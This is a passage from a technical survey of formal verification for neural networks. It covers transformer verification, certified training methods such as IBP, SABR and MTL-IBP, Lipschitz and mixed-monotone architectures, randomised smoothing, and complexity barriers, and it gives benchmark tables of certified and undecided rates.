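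Removing the curved functions doesn't always make verification easy either. In LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on quadrotor stability, the proposers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that no trigonometric functions remained. Ladner and colleagues list just 275 parameters and six inputs for the benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances. The other tools proved none, and each found at most nine counterexamples.

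### Networks made of jumps

The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones. Like a ReLU, and unlike sines and products, it has two straight pieces, so a split at 0 makes its relaxation exact. Before the split, however, the relaxation has to cover the jump. For an input between −0.1 and 0.1, the relaxed output at 0 can be anything from −1 to 1, while the relaxation of a ReLU on the same range has an error of at most 0.05.

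Narrowing the input range of a sign function doesn't reduce the approximation error as long as the range contains 0. A smaller perturbation radius therefore only reduces the number of unstable neurons, whereas with ReLUs it also reduces the error at each one. If many inputs to the sign functions are close to 0, a verifier has to carry large errors forward or split many neurons.

The three networks classify between 81.5% and 96.5% of German traffic signs correctly. None of their 45 properties was proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, leaving at most nine that could be. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how well current methods can prove properties of networks with sign activation functions. A better test would use binarised networks trained to resist attacks, so that more of the properties would be true.

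### From small text classifiers to language models

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. It uses explicit formulas for the linear bounds on self-attention, which avoids a slow search for each bound. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues presented DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes a set of activations as a central point plus a combination of shared noise terms, so it records how activations vary together.

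Both methods bound a network without branching. Shi and colleagues ran DeepT on their 300 vision-transformer instances, and it proved two. They had already removed the images that CROWN-type bounds could prove, so this result is weak evidence of how DeepT performs on easier images.

Later work has concentrated on softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds and tested them on three small attention networks for handwritten digits and a transformer that classifies sentence sentiment. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) works on an extended zonotope that can represent more complicated shapes. Existing versions of this zonotope rely on mixed-integer solvers, whose running time grows exponentially. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT developers released ZonoGPT, a proposed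 step towards using zonotopes to verify large GPT models.

Text also raises the question of which inputs a property should cover. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every sequence, and concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs. This worst case does not apply in the same way to verifiers that read the network's weights. They already cover infinitely many images at once by bounding the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs.

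Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build such a region for text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. For each token in a sentence, they find the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of its synonyms, then combine these sets across the sentence. If ten words each have five options, one region covers all 9.8 million possible sentences. The region also contains points that don't correspond to real words, so a proof may fail because of an input that doesn't match any real sentence.

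Ladner and Althoff verify a property of interpretability tools rather than of the model's answers. Researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for one layer of a language model and read off features that people can understand. Ladner and Althoff prove a limit δ on how far the simpler network's output can differ from the original layer's across a region. They search for the smallest δ the verifier can prove, and use attacks to find a lower bound on the largest difference. The uncertainty is therefore the gap between these two bounds rather than a rate of undecided cases.

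On GPT-2, one type of stand-in had a verified δ below 1 at layer 1. That is not especially small, since rewording the input changed the model's own activations by a similar amount. Results were worse at later layers. The attacks also found larger differences there, so loose verification alone can't explain the decline.

Ladner and Althoff's guarantees each cover a single layer because, they write, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They build a separate region at each layer from the activations that reworded inputs produced there, but they do not prove that the region contains everything the earlier layers could produce.

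The table sets this guarantee beside two others that also cover less than a full language model:

| Work | What it checks | Inputs covered | Result | Whole language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, 2026 results | Classifier with 4,000 parameters | Boxes around embeddings of reworded sentences | 418 of 1,080 proved, 662 falsified | No, the embedding model is outside the proof |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) | Circuits extracted from a transformer | A declared set of inputs | Solver-checked agreement | No, only the extracted circuit |
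| Ladner and Althoff | One layer and its stand-in | A region built from synonyms | A proved limit on the difference | No, one layer at a time |

safeNLP shows how misleading a decided fraction can be for language. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances, yet the language model had finished its work before the verified part began. If a new rewording produces an embedding outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it, even when the meaning is unchanged.

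Even with tight bounds for every operation, verifying a full-sized model would strain a graphics processor's memory. Standard bound propagation keeps the weights and the relaxation's coefficients on one processor, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, so a 100-token text has 76,800 activations at each layer. A full table of coefficients linking two such layers would have 5.9 billion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 23.6 gigabytes, nearly all of the 24 gigabytes on the graphics processor that most teams used in the 2026 competition. A tool can compute the table in parts, but this takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt methods from large-scale model training to spread the work over several processors, which eases the memory limit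 but doesn't tighten the bounds.

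## Networks trained or built to be verified

Most of the comparisons so far applied verifiers to existing networks. Developers can also make a network easier to verify, either by training it so that its bounds stay tight or by choosing an architecture whose bounds are easy to compute. Both approaches can remove most undecided cases, but they usually make the network less accurate.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

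Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives wrong or hesitant answers. Certified training computes this loss from guaranteed bounds. The simplest version uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic described earlier, and handles each training image in four steps:

1. Form the box of all images within ε of the original.
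2. Pass the box through the network. If a layer has weights W and constants b, a box with centre c and half-width r becomes a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval.
3. Compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over each rival class.
4. Calculate the loss as if these bounds were the actual margins, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

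The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), where m₁, m₂, … are the correct class's margins over its rivals. If there is one rival and the correct class leads it by 3 on the original image, this loss is 0.05. If IBP can only guarantee a margin of −1, the certified loss is 1.31, so training keeps changing the weights even though the network already classifies the image correctly.

Training can reduce the certified loss by narrowing the intervals inside the network or by moving a neuron's interval away from zero, which makes the neuron stable. Permanently inactive neurons are especially helpful because they output 0 and so add no width, but they contribute nothing to the classification.

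Interval bounds can be enormous early in training, so developers start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually. Surprisingly, networks trained on tighter bounds usually perform worse. This is because tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise, according to earlier theoretical work cited in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

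### Combining bounds with attacks

IBP training overestimates how badly the network can fail within the box, while adversarial training underestimates it because it uses only the worst point an attack finds. The best current methods combine the two.

SABR first runs an attack, then draws a smaller box of half-width λε around the point it found, shifted if necessary to stay inside the original box. It then applies IBP only to this smaller box. The method is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. The resulting bounds don't cover the rest of the original box, but they are used only for training. A sound verifier checks the whole box afterwards.

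MTL-IBP combines the losses instead of shrinking the box. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as

L = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver,

where L_adv is the loss at the point the attack found and L_ver is the IBP loss over the whole box. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) If the attack in the example above reduced the margin to 1.5, L_adv would be 0.20. The combined loss would be 0.21 with α = 0.01 and 0.76 with α = 0.5.

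Even with a small α, L_ver can have a large effect on the loss. If IBP could guarantee only a margin of −100, L_ver would be about 100, and with α = 0.01 it would add 1.0 to the loss, five times as much as the attack. This contribution shrinks as the bounds tighten.

On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy under branch and bound sometimes rose and then fell, because beyond a certain point the loss of correct answers outweighed the gain in proofs. The best trade-offs came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, but around 0.5 at ε = 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and the initial bounds need to be tighter.

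They also tested the common assumption that a training loss works best when it is close to the true worst-case loss. The best settings did not give the closest approximation. Their training loss overestimated a branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

### Fewer unstable neurons, fewer undecided cases

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with each of the main methods. It estimated the share of unstable neurons by running each trained network on 50 random perturbations of an image and counting the neurons that switched state. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the network trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

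They also measured accuracy under attack, so the undecided share can be calculated by subtraction. The figures below are percentages of all CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
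| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |

In the MTL-IBP loss, α = 0 corresponds to adversarial training and α = 1 to IBP. As the loss puts more weight on guaranteed bounds, the undecided share falls from about 72% with adversarial training to 3.28% with MTL-IBP and 0.11% with IBP. The networks have the same architecture, so size does not explain these differences, but they also differ in other training settings.

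The figure for adversarial training is rough because Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only ten images. It proved none of them, but if 10% of all images were provable, a sample of ten would still contain no provable ones about a third of the time.

IBP has the lowest undecided share, with nearly every image decided, while MTL-IBP leaves about 30 times as many undecided. But MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 percentage points higher, because IBP gives many more wrong or fragile answers.

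MTL-IBP depends more on a strong verifier than IBP does. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published versions of these methods and checked them with CROWN bounds, without branching. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was 18.7 percentage points for MTL-IBP, 17.8 for SABR and 4.3 for IBP. In De Palma and colleagues' own results, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 51.35% with CROWN to 63.24% with branch and bound. If branching became too slow on a much larger network, MTL-IBP would lose most of this gain, while IBP would lose little.

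### Making certified networks larger

Interval bounds get looser as a network grows. For example, if a layer rotates a square of inputs by 45 degrees, interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the result in an upright square whose sides are √2 times as long. After eight such layers, every point is back where it started, but the interval box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

Mao, Müller and colleagues call the ratio of the two widths propagation tightness. It is 1/16 in this example and 1 when IBP is exact. For a two-layer network with random starting weights and no ReLUs, they show that it is roughly √(π/2d), where d is the number of hidden neurons. This gives 0.056 for 500 neurons, and quadrupling the number of neurons halves it. Adding layers reduces tightness more. With 500 neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most about 0.003 for four layers and at most about 0.0002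 for six.

IBP training can remove nearly all of this looseness. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it raised tightness to 0.803 at ε = 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, while adversarial training left it at 0.001 and 0.007. These values are for very small boxes around each image, within which no neuron changes state.

But tight bounds restrict what the network can compute. An input usually reaches an output through many hidden neurons, and some paths raise the output while others lower it. If two paths contribute +3 and −3, they cancel, but IBP adds their sizes and gets 6. For two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all the paths between each input and output have the same sign. Ten inputs and ten outputs form 100 pairs, and generally the signs of only 19 can be chosen freely. The network with a tightness of 0.977 classified 42.2% of unperturbed images correctly.

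The experiments on trained networks support the prediction that training can offset added width more easily than added depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP-certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width, this accuracy kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Both results measure how well the networks fit the training images rather than how well they generalise.

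On test images, the effect of width was small:

| Data and radius | Method | Width | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1×, 2× | 67.93, 68.06 | 55.85, 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 1×, 2× | 78.43, 80.46 | 60.87, 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1×, 2× | 79.24, 79.89 | 62.84, 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1×, 2× | 47.35, 47.83 | 34.17, 33.98 |
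| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1×, 2× | 50.78, 51.56 | 34.12, 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.5×, 1×, 2× | 24.47, 25.33, 25.40 | 18.76, 19.46, 19.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 0.5×, 1×, 2× | 27.56, 28.63, 28.97 | 20.54, 21.21, 21.36 |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty on interval bounds. On handwritten digits, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy by 0.09 to 0.47 points. In Mao and colleagues' figures, greater width slightly lowered certified accuracy for IBP at 8/255, although they write that it improved certified accuracy in every setting.

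Many of these changes could be due to chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they count only larger differences as significant. Only two of the five CIFAR-10 comparisons show a significant gain in certified accuracy. Still, nearly all the changes are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if width had no effect.

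Extra width can also leave more cases undecided, as it did for Ladner and colleagues' pair of networks at 2/255. Both had higher standard accuracy than any network in the table above, which suggests that their training did less to tighten the bounds. Extra width may raise certified accuracy when training keeps the bounds tight and lower it otherwise.

Kaulen and colleagues compared networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a time limit of 300 seconds per image. The wide version of CNN7 did very well overall, but the ordinary version accounted for more than half of SABR's best trade-offs, especially those with high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues caution that the short time limit may have favoured smaller networks.

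Another possible reason for the small gains is that certified networks leave much of their capacity unused. On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* found that none of the certified training methods could keep more neurons active at the larger radius. The extra neurons in a wider network add little if they stay inactive.

### Tuning and size

Researchers have usually compared these methods by publishing one network per method, each with a single balance between standard and certified accuracy. Two methods can then look different just because their developers chose different balances. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's full set of best trade-offs, called its Pareto front. A network belongs to the front if no other network from that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

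They ran 300 training trials for each method and setting, evaluated the resulting networks with bounds that take little compute, and used α,β-CROWN only on the most promising ones. The table compares some of the results with those in the original publications. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | Method | Original | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84, 52.85 | 71.40, 55.54 |
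| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52, 53.97 | 76.78, 59.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24, 62.84 | 81.96, 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94, 34.97 | 52.59, 35.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35, 35.44 | 54.18, 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85, 20.46 | 40.61, 28.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56, 26.09 | 39.80, 30.45 |

Retuning raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method that tightens the final bounds with CROWN, by 5.9 points at 2/255. It raised SABR's by 8.4 points on Tiny ImageNet, whereas doubling the standard width had added 0.15 points. Comparisons between network sizes are therefore hard to interpret unless each size has been tuned separately, because a small difference in tuning could hide the effect of size or be mistaken for it.

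At a radius of 8/255, retuned IBP comes within 0.2 points of retuned MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. *CTBENCH* also found that the advantage of newer methods shrank after fair tuning.

The retuned figures somewhat overestimate performance on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images, which they call "clearly problematic". When they tuned on separate validation images at 2/255, every front was worse. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

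### Networks with bounded sensitivity

An architecture can limit how fast its outputs change, whatever weights training finds. A function g is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between them. Let g be the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, and let its value at the original image be m. Then

g(x′) ≥ m − L‖x′ − x‖.

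The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance is less than m/L, so the prediction cannot change within that radius. With m = 0.5 and L = 2, for example, the certified radius is 0.25.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. It involves no search that could time out, so a longer time limit cannot help. If the radius to be verified is larger than m/L, the certificate fails, and the case is undecided unless an attack finds a counterexample. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help either, because it multiplies both m and L by ten.

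It is difficult to keep L small without making the network useless. The constants of successive layers multiply, so fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a combined bound of 117. Fifty layers with a constant of 0.9 give 0.005, which leaves almost no difference between the scores of different classes. Designers therefore try to keep each layer's constant close to 1 while preserving as much of the signal as possible.

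Much of this work measures changes to the input by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, whereas the boxes in earlier sections limit the largest change to any coordinate. A Euclidean ball of radius r contains a box only if the box's limit ε is at most r/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 coordinates, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers a box of only 0.65/255. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, even a radius of 1 covers only about 0.66/255. Certifying a large network in Euclidean distance is therefore a different problem from certifying one over a box of 2/255 or 8/255.

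SortNet limits how much its output can change relative to the largest change in any input coordinate, so its results can be compared directly with those of certified training. De Palma and colleagues compare the best published SortNet results with their own. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Data and radius | SortNet | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72, 56.94 | 80.11, 63.24 |
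| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84, 40.39 | 53.35, 35.44 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69, 18.18 | 37.56, 26.09 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 14.79, 9.54 | 20.15, 12.13 |

SortNet is clearly better at 8/255 and clearly worse at the smaller radii. This may be because the output of a network robust to large perturbations has to change slowly anyway, so the built-in limit restricts it less. These figures don't include SortNet's accuracy under attack, so they don't give its undecided share.

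### Mixed-monotone networks

Another design avoids the build-up of errors from layer to layer. If a function never decreases when any of its inputs increases, its lowest value over a box is at the lower corner and its highest is at the upper corner. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two such functions:

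f(x) = p(x) − q(x).

Both p and q are networks with no negative weights and with activation functions that never decrease. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, the output must lie between

p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a).

Computing these bounds takes two runs of the network, one at each corner, whatever its depth. IBP would give the same bounds on this network, because without negative weights nothing cancels inside p or q. Cancellation happens only in the final subtraction, so only that step can make the bounds loose.

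The bounds can still be quite loose. Take f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Writing it as p(x) − q(x) with p(x) = x and q(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. Using p(x) = min(x, 1) and q(x) = max(x − 1, 0) instead tightens them to −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no choice of p and q can give a range narrower than the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. Here the total variation is 2, twice the width of the true range.

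Splitting the interval in half removes the problem in this example, because the better choice then gives exactly 0 to 1 on each half. A function that goes up and down many times is harder to bound. If it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back ten times, its total variation is 20, so the bounds over the whole interval are at least 20 times too wide.

Training can find a good pair because the width of the bounds is easy to compute and can be added to the loss. Fingerhut and colleagues report bounds within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. On deep networks, their bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and zonotopes, and 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN, which took orders of magnitude longer to compute.

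Zonotope propagation does worse on deeper networks because it adds an approximation error at every nonlinear layer, and later layers carry that error forward. It also needs more computation, since the number of noise terms it tracks grows with the number of neurons. The computation CROWN needs grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples it, while the computation for the corner method doubles.

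The effect on accuracy varied. For the motion of a pendulum, an eight-layer mixed-monotone network left 1.3% of the variation in the target unexplained, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. For a system of water tanks, the two were almost equal, at 0.16% and 0.15%. The difference was largest for four-layer networks on a function of one variable, where the mixed-monotone network left about 1% unexplained and the ordinary one 0.02%.

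Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design on two mathematical functions and two dynamical systems, all of them regression tasks. An image classifier may vary much more within a perturbation box, which would raise the minimum width of its bounds. Testing the design on CIFAR-10 would show whether it can compete with certified training on that dataset.

### The cost in accuracy

Without robust training, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to *CTBENCH*. Adversarial training at 2/255 reduces this to 88.67%, and MTL-IBP reduces it to 78.82%. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reaches 54.28%. The drop in accuracy is much smaller on easy tasks. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18% and ordinary training reaches 99.50%.

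Some of this loss comes from training for robustness and also occurs with adversarial training. The rest comes from making the network provable, and the size of that part depends on the radius. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack, 8 points more than MTL-IBP can certify. The real difference may be smaller, because attacks can miss counterexamples. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network reaches 35.93% under attack, only slightly more than MTL-IBP's certified 35.41%, although EDAC reaches 42.48%.

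The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is wider on harder data sets. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier that kept 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. Their best certified accuracy on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, was 13.30% at the much smaller radius of 1/255. The networks and image sizes differ, but those differences probably don't explain most of the gap.

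On Tiny ImageNet, *CTBENCH*'s MTL-IBP network had a standard accuracy of 35.97% and an undecided share of 0.76%. With certified training, a harder task can therefore lower accuracy while the undecided share stays close to zero.

### Existing models and randomised smoothing

These methods offer little help with a model already trained for another purpose. Certified training changes the weights, and the certified networks in *CTBENCH* were trained from scratch with an initialisation designed to control interval bounds. Mixed-monotone networks and networks with built-in Lipschitz limits need a particular architecture from the start. One can calculate a Lipschitz bound for an ordinary network after training, but multiplying the constants of its layers often gives such a large L that m/L is negligible. A developer could train a certified network to imitate the existing model, but the guarantee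 would cover only the new network.

Randomised smoothing can use an existing classifier without changing it. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the most common answer with probability p, that answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of σz, where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

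Because the method only needs to run the classifier, it can handle large models of any architecture. But it has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. If the samples don't show that one class has a clear majority, the method abstains. It tends to work poorly unless the classifier can recognise noisy images, which often requires further training. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original classifier, run once on a slightly altered image, may still give a different answer.

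## A limit of verification or of today's tools

A verifier keeps pace with a family of models if, for a stated property and computing budget, its unknown rate stays below a fixed limit as the models grow. If U(s) is the unknown rate for models of size s, and c is a limit chosen in advance, such as 10%, the condition is

U(s) ≤ c for every size s.

The time budget for verification has to grow with the model, because a large enough network takes longer than any fixed number of seconds to run even once. The budget could be, for example, the time it takes to run the model a million times. If bounding one subproblem takes a fixed multiple of the time for one run, branch and bound can then examine about the same number of subproblems for every model. It can keep deciding typical cases as models grow only if the number of subproblems that a typical proof needs stops growing.

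The property also has to stay the same, including the radius and the number of coordinates that can change. The share of cases with counterexamples has to be tracked because an increase could lower U even if the verifier proved a smaller share of cases.

### Why the rate might rise

Verification may be intrinsically hard, the tools may be immature, or the networks may be unsuitable because nobody trained or built them to be verified. These explanations predict different things:

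| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic hardness | The rate rises for every verifier and every way of building accurate networks, and better tools only delay the rise |
| Immature tools | Newer verifiers lower the rate on the same networks with the same budget |
| Unsuitable networks | The same verifier leaves fewer cases undecided on networks of the same size that were trained or built differently |

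More than one of them can be true. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give figures that separate the effect of the tool from the effect of training. They took a network for handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and trained it in two ways, once against PGD attacks and once using bounds from a linear relaxation. They then tested both versions at ε = 0.1 with three methods. One quickly approximates the bounds that the triangle relaxation allows, another computes the best such bounds exactly, and the third is a mixed-integer solver with an hour per problem. Subtracting the proven lower limit on each network's error from the upper limit gives the undecided share of the test images:

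| Training | Quick triangle bounds | Best triangle bounds | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 55.1% | 45.3% | 18.1% |
| Using relaxed bounds | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0% |

Replacing the best triangle bounds with the solver removed more than half of the undecided cases on the first network. Changing the training removed nearly all of them and raised the error on unperturbed images only from 3.33% to 4.09%. Both networks have only 200 hidden neurons, so even a small network can leave 18% of cases undecided after an hour per problem.

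A table of three methods can't show whether verification is intrinsically hard, because that is a claim about every possible method, and proving it would take a theorem.

### What worst-case hardness covers

Katz and colleagues, who introduced Reluplex, proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists to a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it, including 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

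Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, some true properties have no short proof in any proof system. Better tools would not help with those, because even writing the proof down would take too long.

The usual translations from 3-SAT use one neuron for each true-or-false variable, so they produce wide networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is not limited. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are still open.

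The construction encodes a list of true and false values in the single input as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid codes. The gaps are necessary because a ReLU network's output is continuous and can't jump between answers at a single point. Successive layers extract the digits and check the clauses. Another block of neurons outputs zero only near the 2ⁿ valid codes, which prevents other inputs from being accepted as solutions.

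The polynomial limit described earlier, on combinations of neuron states in networks with few inputs, holds for one hidden layer but not for deeper networks. Two neurons can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces each time, so 30 repetitions give more than a billion pieces on a single input.

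A property can still be hard to verify when it holds by a comfortable margin. Bournez and colleagues also prove that approximating the network's minimum output to within a certain constant error is NP-hard.

These results do not determine the share of undecided cases for trained networks. NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances in an infinite family, and a verifier could fail on all of them and still decide 99.9% of the questions people ask. The hard networks are also unusual. In the narrow construction, the layers that check clauses can amplify a small change in their input by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the formula, whereas robust training pushes a network to respond less to small changes. Bournez and colleagues say they do not intend their results as practical methods for large models.

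The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark is made directly from an NP-complete problem. Its proposer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, yet Ladner and colleagues' results imply that α,β-CROWN failed on at most six of the 100 instances. A verifier can therefore decide most of the examples from a class of problems even when a hardness theorem applies to that class. These formulas are small by the standards of modern logic solvers, however, so the result doesn't show that the difficulty disappears.

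### The convex relaxation barrier

Another kind of theorem limits only particular methods. Salman and colleagues studied verifiers that relax each activation function separately, given lower and upper bounds on its input. For a ReLU, the tightest such convex relaxation is the triangle. They proved that no method in this family can do better than the best triangle bounds, and that the equivalent dual formulations have the same limit.

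To test whether the limit mattered in practice, they solved linear programs for the individual neurons of each network, which took more than 22 processor-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The exact bounds were only modestly better than the quick ones, as the table above shows for one architecture. On handwritten-digit networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest radius at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the relaxation could certify. For networks trained with relaxed bounds, the ratio was below 1.5. Faster or more refined versions of the same relaxation could therefore improve the bounds only slightly.

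Branch and bound is outside this family because splitting a neuron removes its triangle relaxation. Relaxations that consider several neurons jointly are also outside it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but gets past the barrier by considering the neuron's separate inputs as well as their weighted sum.

For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5), where x and y each lie between 0 and 1. The weighted sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the triangle's upper line is 0.25(x + y). At x = 1 and y = 0, this line allows an output of 0.25, although the true output is 0. Looking at x and y separately adds two valid constraints, which are that the output can't exceed 0.5x or 0.5y. Because y = 0 there, the second constraint forces the output to 0.

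Researchers have already found several ways around the barrier, so it supports the explanation that tools are immature. It would suggest that verification is intrinsically hard only if every way around it required too much computation on larger networks. Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier may also matter little for networks trained to have tight bounds.

### Functions that intervals can certify

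Theorems on interval bounds go further and distinguish the difficulty of verifying a network from the difficulty of verifying the function it computes. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function and lets even interval arithmetic compute bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

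The proof cuts the function into horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Suppose the function takes values between 0 and 1, and the slices are 0.1 thick. In some box the function ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The three slices below 0.3 each contribute exactly 0.1, the three above 0.7 contribute nothing, and the four in between each contribute something from 0 to 0.1. Adding these intervals gives 0.3 to 0.7, which is the function's actual range. Interval arithmetic usually gives looser bounds, but it doesn't here because all the slices rise and fall with the same function. The slices at the two ends are less precise, but thinner slices make that error as small as required.

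*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result from ReLU to a broader class of activation functions. It concludes that if a robust classifier exists, any of these activation functions can be used to construct a network that behaves almost identically and that the least computationally demanding verification method can certify. The function a robust classifier computes therefore does not by itself make verification impossible.

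That supports the explanation that today's networks are unsuitable, but only in principle. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. Building one by dividing the input space into a grid, with ten steps for each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image, would require 10^3072 cells. Trained networks are useful because they avoid this kind of construction, and the tight bounds of the intervals-only networks described earlier came with lower accuracy.

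### Proofs based on how a network works

General-purpose verifiers use a network's weights without working out what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify, from the weights, which algorithm a network carries out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an explanation can shorten a proof.

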